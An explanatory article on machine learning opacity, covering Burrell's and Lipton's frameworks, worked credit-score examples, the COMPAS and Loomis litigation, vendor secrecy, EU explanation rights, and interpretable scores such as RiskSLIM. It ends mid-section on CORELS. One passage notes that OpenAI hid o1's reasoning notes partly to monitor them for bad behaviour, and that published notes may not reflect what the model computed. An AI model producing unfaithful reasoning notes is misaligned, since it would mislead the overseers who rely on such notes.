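# Whether machine learning must be a black box, and other common misconceptions about the field

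## What people mean when they call machine learning a black box

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. To spot spam or risky loans, programmers collect many past cases with known outcomes and run a procedure that fits a formula to them, rather than writing the rules themselves. Spam filters, credit scores, search engines and chatbots are all built this way. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot see or do not understand. Journalists, lawmakers and many researchers apply the phrase to machine learning as a whole.

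People use "black box" to describe very different situations. One company may refuse to explain how it calculates a credit score, even though the formula would fit on an index card. Another may publish every number in its model, yet its own engineers still can't explain why the model gave one answer rather than another. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of what machine learning produces.

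### How training produces a model

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will fail to repay. It has records of 10,000 old loans. Each record contains information such as income or the number of late payments, called input variables, and an outcome, which is whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The bank's programmers choose a general form of formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training determines those numbers.

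The arithmetic is short when there is only one input variable. Let x be the number of late payments, and let the predicted probability of default be p = 1/(1 + e^−(b + wx)), an S-shaped curve that always lies between 0 and 1. The parameters b and w start at zero, so the formula at first gives every borrower a probability of 0.5. Suppose the first record is a borrower with two late payments who defaulted. The right answer is 1, so the error is 0.5. To reduce it, the procedure uses a rule derived from calculus, changing w in proportion to the error times x and b in proportion to the error alone. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 0.1 and b becomes 0.05, and the formula now gives the same borrower a probability of 0.56. The procedure repeats this for all the records, usually many times over, until the error stops falling. The programmers then test the result on loans they kept out of training.

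Neural networks learn by the same kind of small adjustments, but their formula is much longer. It consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds them up, and passes on a result. The largest networks have many billions of parameters.

In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine distinguish the training sample (here, the 10,000 records), the training engine (the procedure that does the nudging) and the learned model (the formula with its final numbers). A company can hide any of these and show the rest. The Conversation's *What is a black box?* explains that developers often hide the model because the procedure is often public knowledge, so hiding it protects little. Some developers hide the data.

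The model is also part of a larger product. The bank adds a cutoff, perhaps a rule against lending to anyone under 21, and a loan officer who can overrule the computer. A customer who asks why the bank refused a loan may be asking about the product, and the true answer may be that a manager raised the cutoff last month, which examining the model would not reveal.

### Where the phrase comes from

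The black box began as an engineer's problem. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, gave it a chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a book about the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. An engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals, and has to work out what is inside by applying any voltage or shock to the inputs and watching the outputs. Sometimes the box was real, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight broke down and someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair. Ashby saw the same problem in a doctor testing a patient with brain damage and in a child working a door handle. *Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) follows the idea through the cyberneticians' personal writings and publications.

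Ashby concluded that everything an experimenter can learn from a closed box is some rearrangement of the record of its inputs and outputs, and that this record is never enough to determine the mechanism inside. For example, a circuit that conducts only when two relays are both switched on can be wired in indefinitely many ways without changing its behaviour.

By the 1990s the phrase had become a common complaint about neural networks. Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, counted it among the major criticisms of them. But its meaning had changed. Ashby's engineer could not open the box, whereas a researcher can print every weight in a neural network and repeat every calculation, but still not understand the results. According to The Conversation, people sometimes call a system a "glass box" when its algorithm, data and model are all public,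 yet researchers still call parts of it a black box.

### Secrecy, missing knowledge and complexity

The usual way to distinguish the meanings of "black box" comes from *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), which describes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank people and things, such as fraud detectors, loan and insurance screening, and search engines. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, where the workings are open to inspection but the person affected cannot read code or statistics. The third comes from the character of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which people use them, and it remains after full disclosure to experts.

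The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A court or regulator can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, and litigants have challenged scores because they were secret. Training or hiring an expert addresses illiteracy, but neither remedy helps with complexity. One system can also have all three problems, so a company that wins an argument about complexity may still be keeping information secret.

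Burrell's scheme leaves open whether opacity is a property of the system, like its size, or a relation between the system and somebody with particular access, skills and aims. Facchini and Termine complain that most technical writing treats it as a property, calling neural networks opaque and decision trees, rules and linear formulas transparent without asking to whom. They offer two counterexamples. Neuroscientists who study human vision regard deep neural networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because a network shows how something built roughly like a brain could carry out the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease will find a decision tree and a neural network equally opaque, since neither reveals the mechanism.

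The biologist's case stretches the word. A biologist can understand a decision tree perfectly and still not understand the disease, because the missing knowledge is about cells rather than the model. Facchini and Termine call this link opacity and distinguish it from access opacity, the failure to understand the system itself, which is more relevant here. They list three causes of access opacity, close to Burrell's: the designer's policy on disclosure, the person's background knowledge, and the system's complexity relative to limited human cognitive resources. All three involve a person, so access opacity is a relation between a system and a person.

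Whether a model is opaque depends partly on who is reading it, but people's patience and training vary only so much. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, says that a "reasonable" time for working through a model is subjective, but that human limits confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. A five-line score and a network with a hundred billion parameters differ in size by about ten orders of magnitude. Secrecy or a lack of training can make a model opaque to a bank's customer but not to the bank's own analyst. The largest models are opaque to anyone who tries to understand them by reading them directly, so it does little harm to call opacity a property of those models.

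### Three levels of transparency, tried on one loan

An interpretable model is designed so that a person can follow its computation without a separate explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. It might be a sentence, a highlighted region of an image, or a list of similar past cases. The explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, but nothing guarantees that it does. Lipton remarks that people are interpretable only in the post-hoc way. They give reasons for their decisions, but they may not arrive at those reasons by the same process that led to the decisions.

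Lipton also breaks transparency itself into three levels:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and the parameters and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single best answer.

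An invented loan application shows how these come apart. Suppose the bank uses a points score and lends at 4 points or more.

| Line of the score | Points | This applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No late payment in the past two years | +3 | 0 |
| Owes less than a third of total credit limit | +2 | +2 |
| More than three years in the same job | +1 | +1 |
| Accounts more than five years old on average | +1 | +1 |
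| More than three credit applications in six months | −2 | −2 |
| **Total** | | **2** |

The bank refuses. Anyone can check the sum in seconds and see that the total would have been 4 without the recent burst of credit applications. Every line has a plain meaning. The third level depends on how the bank chose the points. It could have used a committee, rounded off a statistical model or run a computer search, and only some of these methods come with a proof that no better score exists.

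Suppose the bank now uses a forest of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a verdict. The programmers grow each tree on a different random draw of the old loans, and the forest's decision is the majority verdict. Say 310 trees vote to refuse the loan. If each tree is ten questions deep, checking this decision takes 5,000 comparisons, or about seven hours at five seconds each. Reading the whole forest would take far longer, because a tree of that depth can hold 1,023 questions and the forest over half a million. Lipton suggests that simulatability has two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to produce a single output. The forest is surprisingly decomposable, since each question ("is income below 30,000?") is in plain English, but it still doesn't give the applicant a reason for the refusal. The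 procedure for growing the trees is short and public, though a second run with different random draws will produce a different forest.

The last example is a neural network that is tiny by current standards, with 20 input variables, two layers of 100 neurons and one output. It has 12,301 parameters. One decision takes 12,100 multiplications, which a clerk with a calculator could do in about 34 hours. The clerk would then have confirmed the refusal without knowing the grounds for it. The input variables mean something, but nobody can read a meaning off the weight of 0.37 that joins the fourteenth neuron of one layer to the sixty-second of the next. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that several concepts share the same neurons in a network. Lipton wrote in 2016 that researchers did not understand why the training procedure works on neural networks and could not guarantee in advance that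 it would work on a new problem.

Lipton argues that a model's type does not determine whether people can understand it. A linear formula, which multiplies each input variable by a weight and adds up the results, becomes unreadable when it has thousands of variables, and a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact network. Linear formulas often match a network's accuracy only after engineers have combined the raw data in complicated ways, so the weights apply to quantities with no everyday meaning. Even a weight that looks clear can mislead. For example, vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, because people at high risk are the most likely to get vaccinated.

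The three levels also don't form a hierarchy, because a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, treats any simulatable model as decomposable and algorithmically transparent. But if the bank replaced the five descriptions in its score with the labels V1 to V5, a customer could still do the sum in seconds without knowing what any line was about.

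### The popular argument and its opposite

The case for calling the whole field a black box usually goes something like this:

1. Nobody writes a machine learning model by hand. A training procedure sets its parameters from examples.
2. What training produces is too complex for a person to read.
3. A system that nobody can read is a black box.
4. Therefore machine learning is a black box.

Premise 1 is true of nearly everything in the field, but it does not prove the conclusion, because training can set the points in a five-line score just as it sets the weights in a network. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, which uses the same S-shaped formula as the example above with more input variables. According to Lipton, the company cites interpretability as a reason for the choice. Premise 2 therefore holds for only some models, while the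 argument needs it to hold for all. Premise 3 is weak because a person who cannot read a network line by line may still learn a good deal about how it works by changing parts of it and measuring what happens, which was never possible with a sealed bomb-sight.

An explanation of a model's output may not be faithful to how the model produced it. Some people overlook this when they claim that researchers have solved the black box problem. They argue that talk of black boxes is out of date because software can now attach an explanation to any output of any model and scientists can look inside neural networks. Benítez and colleagues offered an interpretation of neural networks in 1997 so that the networks would "no longer be seen as black boxes", but people continued to call them that. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users may end up, deliberately or not, with plausible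 but misleading ones. He compares this to college admissions, where officials have credited decisions to virtues such as "leadership" that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

### Whether "interpretable" means anything definite

The philosopher Maya Krishnan disputes an assumption both sides share, that there is a fact about whether a model is interpretable. Krishnan argues that "interpretable", "explicable" and "understandable" have no exact meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, captures what they mean. Krishnan adds that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as showing that a decision was justified or that a lender does not discriminate, and that treating interpretability itself as the problem hides other ways to achieve those goals.

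On the first point Lipton largely agrees, having found that papers used the term for several different ideas, but he proposes that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition and show that the model meets it. One way to show this is to test people on the model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey in which respondents answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, with the rate of correct answers used as a measure of simulatability. For decomposability, they answered questions about how the formula behaves when one variable moves within a range. In an earlier experiment, people estimated the output of a linear model, and the researchers recorded the size of their errors. Each of these studies measures something definite, but no standard protocol exists, so their results are hard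 to compare.

Krishnan's complaint still describes much of the literature. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls interpretability ill-defined, then uses Lipton's three levels and caps the depth of its decision trees to make them simulatable. But it defines algorithmic transparency as openness of the path from input to output, whereas Lipton meant an understanding of the training procedure. A reader who saw only the term would miss the difference. A neural network with published weights arguably qualifies under the newer definition but does not under Lipton's.

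The point about ends is partly right. A regulator can check whether a bank refuses one ethnic group more often than another by comparing refusal rates, without seeing inside the model. Other faults are much easier to find by reading the model. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same amount. Anyone who reads the second line of the invented score can see that loophole. Tests on past loans could miss it, because the line may have predicted repayment well until borrowers learned to exploit it.

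## Vendors who withhold how their systems work

Secrecy is opacity caused by a system's owner withholding the model, the data behind it or the reasons for its outputs. For example, customers could find the loophole in the bank's invented score only if the bank let them see how the score works.

### A test for secrecy

If a vendor published its model with all the parameters, the data used to train and check it, and the documentation, people could answer some of their questions about the system. Secrecy is the obstacle to answering those questions. If competent people still couldn't answer a question with all this material, the obstacle is something else, often complexity and sometimes just that nobody has done the study.

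The test applies to questions rather than to whole systems. COMPAS, for example, is American software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Lawyers and judges in a Wisconsin case raised questions much like these about it:

| Question about COMPAS | Would publication answer it? |
| --- | --- |
| How much did twelve past arrests add to this man's score? | Yes |
| Does the program count being male as a risk? | Yes |
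| What population does it compare him with? | Yes, from the documentation |
| How well does it predict reoffending in Wisconsin? | No. Somebody has to follow offenders there and count |
| Will this particular man commit another crime? | No. The score describes groups of similar people |

Complexity is not the main obstacle to understanding any of the cases in the table. It would be for a chatbot with billions of parameters, because publishing the model would still not explain why it gave a particular answer.

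### Secret or published, readable or unreadable

Whether a model is secret or published, people with access to it may or may not be able to understand it, and all four combinations exist.

| | People can read it | People cannot read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Secret** | COMPAS's violence scale | OpenAI's o3 |
| **Published** | Public Safety Assessment | Apertus 70B |

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, printed the formula for the tool's violence scale in its 2015 guide for practitioners. The formula is a weighted sum of five items, including age and age at first arrest, but the guide has letters where the weights should be. A defence lawyer could follow the sum if the numbers were filled in. The Public Safety Assessment, a similar tool for judges deciding whether to release people before trial, uses nine factors, and its makers publish the points for each. Courts can evidently use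 risk scores without hiding the calculation from defendants.

The makers of Apertus 70B, a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters, published its weights, training data and training code. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions drawn from the EU's AI Act. Apertus 70B came first with 38 points out of 42, against an average of 26.9. Anyone can download it, but that does not make it readable. OpenAI has not released the weights of o3, a model from 2025, and releasing them would not make o3 readable either.

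Developers of published models also vary in how much they disclose. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable publicly downloadable releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Users can run and modify those models but cannot find out exactly what went into them.

### COMPAS in court

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which scored his risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from one to ten. All three scores were high. The judge cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation.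 Loomis received six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

Northpointe regarded COMPAS as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors or calculated the scores. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because he could not check whether the information used to sentence him was accurate. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. The court reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about him. It said he could check, for instance, that he had twelve arrests, and could argue that other evidence showed the scores to be wrong.

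Loomis could verify what information went into COMPAS but not how the program used it. This mattered when he argued that the program counted being male as a risk factor. The state replied that it assessed everyone in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender. Inspecting the model would have settled the dispute, which the court noted arose because the method was proprietary. The court ruled without determining who was right. It held that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate either way, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

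The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live in the community under supervision. Reports containing a COMPAS assessment must also caution the judge in writing that the vendor has invoked secrecy over the weights, that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, that nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), a Wisconsin State Public Defender's note, reports that the developer himself said he had not designed it for that purpose. Loomis's sentence stood, partly because the trial judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis v. Wisconsin*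 in 2017.

The cautions help a judge see that information is missing, but they don't supply it. In 2017 the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York State who also lacked information about his score. A parole board had turned him down in 2016 despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, and a high COMPAS score counted against him. Rodriguez went through the form and found a wrong answer. By the Wisconsin court's reasoning, this gave him what he needed to challenge the score. But he didn't know the weights, so he couldn't show the board how far the mistake had raised it. He won release in 2017 with the score still uncorrected.

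Outsiders could measure how well COMPAS performs despite its secrecy, because they needed only its scores and a record of who reoffended. Researchers commissioned by California's prison department reported in 2007 that they could not recommend the tool for individuals. A 2010 study for the same department called it reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard of accuracy. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Researchers have also compared COMPAS with much simpler rules. A court can use such studies to see how often the tool is wrong across thousands of people, but not to work out how one wrong answer affected Rodriguez's score.

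### Houston's teachers and Michigan's patients

Houston's school district used a statistical model from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept its equations and source code secret. The district did not check the scores and could not explain how the company produced them. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, threw out several claims but let the procedural due process claim proceed, because teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores.

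Smith reasoned that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm and this denies people due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and leave the trade secret alone, so he did not order SAS to reveal anything. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. Under this approach, the consequences of secrecy fall on the institution that chose to buy a secret product, rather than on the defendant, as they did in Wisconsin.

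Secrecy was only part of the problem in Houston. The union's expert saw more of the program than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores. Teachers' scores also depended on one another, so correcting one error could change the rest. Even if the formula had been published, a teacher would have needed the whole district's test records to calculate a score, and the district could hardly release those because they were children's records.

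Epic Systems, which makes the record-keeping software in many American hospitals, sold those hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported in its own documents that the model's accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.83, measured as the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A perfect model would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5. Doctors could not inspect the model, and Epic had published little about how it tested the model. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an accuracy of 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised alerts for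 18% of all patients.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. The medical news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that the company had overhauled the model, advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients, and made it rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. An order for antibiotics often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on it may give its warning after the doctor has acted. Secrecy kept this risk from clinicians, who would have had reason to worry on the first day if they could have read the list of input variables. Reading alone could not have produced the figure of 0.63, though. Somebody had to run the model on Michigan's patients and compare its warnings with what happened to them.

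### What people can demand in the European Union

A woman in Austria, whom the courts call CK, tried to get a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the assessment, and an Austrian court agreed in 2019, but the company supplied nothing more, and the office responsible for enforcement decided the company had done enough.

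CK went back to court, and a judge in Vienna appointed an expert to say what an adequate answer would contain. The expert asked for the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. That sounds much like the points table for the invented loan, which suggests that people could read the model if they were allowed to see it.

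The Vienna court referred the case to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. In February 2025 that court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand the decision well enough to contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, and a company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The court suggested that telling someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result might be enough.

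That suggestion would help with unreadable models too. The owner can change an applicant's income or address, run the model again and report the new score, without anyone understanding how the model reached it. It would also have given Rodriguez what he lacked. However, the right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It may not cover a score that an official weighs alongside other evidence.

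Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets relieved it of any further duty. The court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot decide this in advance, so the court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The same procedure applies when an explanation would expose other people's data. This mattered in CK's case because the expert also wanted a list of other scores produced by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check that the explanation was true.

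### What AI companies keep private

The companies that build large AI models have more to disclose than a credit bureau does, and researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT track how much they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked thirteen companies against 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they built their main model, the model itself and how people use it.

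| Company | Score out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| xAI, Midjourney | 14 each |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies scored an average of 41, down from 58 in 2024. The average fell partly because the researchers replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators, made several of them stricter and added four companies that scored poorly. The nine companies that appeared in both editions averaged 49 in the new one. But companies also became less open in some respects. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the companies the researchers approached, 30% agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

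The companies disclose least about their training data. Eight of the thirteen earned no points for describing its properties, such as its size, languages or subjects. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licenses. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored nothing for basic information about the model, such as its size and general design. None of the thirteen reported how much its test questions overlapped with the training data, which a buyer would need to know before trusting the test results.

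Five of the companies let anyone download the weights of their main model, and Wan and colleagues found that these companies score higher on average. But two of the five, DeepSeek and Alibaba, finished in the bottom half. Someone with a copy of DeepSeek-R1 has every parameter but still doesn't know what text it learned from. If DeepSeek published its training data, people could find out whether a particular book was in it, but they still couldn't follow how that book shaped the weights.

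Some companies also withhold text that the model itself writes. Reasoning models produce long working notes before giving an answer. When OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary and hid the full notes. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage and the user's experience. It also wanted to monitor the notes for signs of bad behaviour, and for that purpose it preferred not to train the model to keep them presentable. DeepSeek-R1 shows its notes in full. In 2025, Wan and colleagues added an indicator for whether users can see this intermediate text. Publishing the notes would not establish whether they are faithful to what the model computed.

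### A dashboard is not a model

Sift, a company that sells fraud detection to online businesses, says in its article *Machine Learning Isn't Always a Black Box* that the black box idea is a myth. It concedes that many vendors explain nothing, but offers its own product as a counterexample. Customers get a score for how likely an order or a user is to be fraudulent, and can log in to a dashboard to see the reasons for the score and the raw data and activity behind the charts. Jason Tan, then Sift's chief executive, said in 2015 that algorithms such as decision forests are easy to visualise.

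The title is true, as the Public Safety Assessment shows, but Sift's product is weaker evidence for it. The article describes no way for a customer to read the model, such as seeing its parameters or following the branches of its trees. Suppose a shop sees on the dashboard that an order scored 85 because the delivery address was new and the buyer had tried three cards. The shop can check that both statements are true, but it cannot check that they produced the 85 or work out what the score would have been with one card. It depends on Sift for that, and how reliable such explanations are is a separate question.

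The article also conflates secrecy with complexity. It begins with vendors that offer no insight into their results, a problem they could fix by disclosing more. It then discusses the difficulty of putting an accurate model's reasoning into words, which Sift's own engineers also face. It offers visualisation as the remedy for both. Sift is right that a good dashboard benefits its customers by helping their fraud analysts decide which orders to look at first, but a shopper whose order the shop cancels never sees that dashboard.

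### Why vendors keep secrets

Vendors usually withhold how their systems work to protect themselves from competitors. A company that has spent years working out which factors predict loan default does not want a rival to copy the list. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits give AI companies a reason to say little about their training data, and that publishing a model's risks could help people who want to sue over them. These pressures apply across the industry, yet the scores range from 14 to 95. IBM earned every available point for disclosing how it built its model, including the cost, which it put at about $10 million. Wan and colleagues conclude that how much a company discloses depends more on its own choice than on its circumstances. IBM may have less to lose, however, because its model is small and cheap by the standards of the leading companies. That would not explain why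 Midjourney and Mistral earned no points in the same category.

Courts have found ways to accommodate genuine trade secrets. Under the EU's procedure, a judge or regulator sees the secret first, and the Houston ruling left the secret untouched while threatening the policy that relied on it. Legislatures can also require disclosure. California now requires AI developers to publish documentation about their training data, and the EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training data. xAI challenged the California law in federal court, arguing that it violated the company's trade secrets and right to free speech. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that a district court upheld the law's core requirements and that the case is continuing.

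Vendors also fear that people will game a published model, as borrowers could by asking for a higher credit limit in the invented score. How much this matters depends on what the model measures. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which defendants cannot change. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) gives the example of a lender whose model learns that well-dressed applicants tend to repay. Applicants who found out could dress better to get a loan. Kroll argues that the lender should reject such a model, because good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. If people can cheat a model that easily, keeping it secret only hides the fault. In fraud detection, even a sound signal may stop working, because thieves change their methods as soon as they learn what gives them away. Sift therefore has a better excuse for secrecy than Northpointe had,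 although it could still let an independent auditor examine the model in confidence.

Security is the strongest argument for keeping the weights of the most capable AI models private, because nobody can take back a file once others have copied it, but it is a much weaker argument for withholding other information. Eight of the thirteen companies in the index described how they protect their weights from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security when they decline to disclose other things. Wan and colleagues think disclosure at that level of detail reduces security little, if at all.

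Kroll argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. Somebody decided what the system was for, built it and judged it good enough to use on people. That person must have had reasons, and others can demand to see them, along with the design documents and test results. Calling the system a black box shifts attention from these people to the machine. Kroll calls it "malpractice" for an organisation to deploy something it has not bothered to understand. He also rejects complexity as an excuse, since aircraft are complex and their makers still give robust guarantees of safety.

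Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, and four years later the state had still not completed a study of whether it worked on people in Wisconsin. Houston used teacher scores that it did not check. Both were large customers that could have made disclosure or testing a condition of the contract. A defendant and some teachers had the strongest interest in seeing the model, but they were not customers and had nothing to bargain with.

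Kroll is also sceptical of the remedy that the EU court later adopted, because an explanation given to one person does not reveal how a system treats groups. CK might learn that a different address would have got her the contract without knowing whether the company marks down women in general. Finding that out requires comparing many people's scores, which is work for a regulator, but that comparison would not have told CK why she was refused.

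The argument is less convincing as a claim about the models themselves. Kroll accepts that the mechanisms of models learned from data are generally hard to understand, and replies that using such models without further investigation is a choice. It is, but an engineer who has the complete design documents and test results for a large neural network knows what it is for and how often it fails, and may still be unable to say what produced a particular failure. The company chose to deploy the network, but it did not choose to make it hard to understand and could not change that just by deciding to.

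## Models that people can read directly

The invented bank's score was easy to read because it had only five lines and used small whole numbers. People have written similar scores by hand for about a century. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes one from 1928 that predicted which prisoners would violate parole, giving them points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Computers can now work out such a model from data while keeping it short enough for a person to read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, helped develop three well-known programs that do this, RiskSLIM, CORELS and GOSDT. She also argues for using such models in place of black boxes, which means that much of the evidence about them comes from one circle of researchers.

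### Points scores

The easy way to get a points score is to train a logistic regression and round its weights, but this can go badly wrong. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model with weights of 5.3 and 6.1 and many others around 0.3 or less. Rounding turns the small weights into zeros, although together they may have mattered a good deal. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) tried plain rounding on records of 41,188 telemarketing calls. Every weight became zero, so the score gave every customer the same 11.9% chance of opening an account.

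Their own program, RiskSLIM, looks for the points table that minimises

average of log(1 + e^(−ys)) over the training cases + C × number of variables used

where s is a person's total score, including a constant that everybody gets, and y is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first part measures error. For example, if the score gives a patient an 88% chance of a seizure, that case contributes 0.13 when the seizure happens and 2.1 when it doesn't. The second part charges a fixed price, C, for every line in the table. The points must be whole numbers in a small range, such as −5 to 5, and users can add conditions of their own, such as a limit of six lines.

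Small adjustments, such as changing a 1 to a 1.05, can't find the best table because the points must be whole numbers. Trying every table isn't feasible either, because there are about 500 trillion ways to pick six variables out of 87 and give each a whole number of points from −5 to 5, excluding zero.

RiskSLIM avoids this problem by using a simpler approximation of the error. If you plotted the error against the points, it would form a smooth bowl. The program calculates the height and slope of the bowl at one table to get a flat plane that touches the bowl there and never rises above it. Many such planes together approximate the bowl and are quick to calculate. The program then divides the possible tables into regions and uses the planes to work out the lowest value each region could contain. If a region can't beat the best table found so far, the program discards it without examining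 the tables inside. When it reaches a promising whole-number table, it adds another plane there. Once no regions remain, it has proved that no permitted table does better on the training data.

Finding the best table can be slow. On an artificial problem with 20 variables, RiskSLIM found a good table in 9 minutes but needed 234 minutes to find the best one. Ustun and Rudin also ran it for up to 20 minutes on each of six real data sets, with a limit of five variables, and it proved that its table was the best possible for two of them.

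With doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, they used RiskSLIM to predict seizures in intensive care patients. The data were 5,427 recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEGs) from 41 hospitals. The result is a score called 2HELPS2B, shown here for an invented patient with a head injury:

| What the doctor looks for | Points | This patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any pattern that repeats more than twice a second | 1 | 0 |
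| Epileptiform discharges, which are spikes typical of epilepsy | 1 | 1 |
| One of three listed patterns, such as regular discharges on one side of the brain | 1 | 1 |
| Fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern | 1 | 0 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3** |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
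| Risk of a seizure in the next 24 hours | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

The patient has a 50% risk. If the family explains that the earlier "seizure" was only a faint, the doctor subtracts a point and the risk falls to 27%. The second table comes from the same S-shaped formula as the loan example, with a constant of −3, so the risk is 1/(1 + e^−(total − 3)).

Short forms are also less likely to contain mistakes like the one on Glenn Rodriguez's COMPAS form. Rudin notes that COMPAS involves more than 130 entries. If people get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error, compared with 6% of six-entry forms.

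*Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that doctors in intensive care units use 2HELPS2B to make treatment decisions. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues, 2026) notes that the score can also help doctors decide how long to monitor a patient's EEG. The score's makers designed it only to predict seizures, but the study examined whether it also indicates which patients will start to recover consciousness. The study found an association, but it included just 33 patients.

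### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that fits a person decides the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced CORELS, a program that searches for the best one. It produced this list from the Broward County records that ProPublica had used to study COMPAS:

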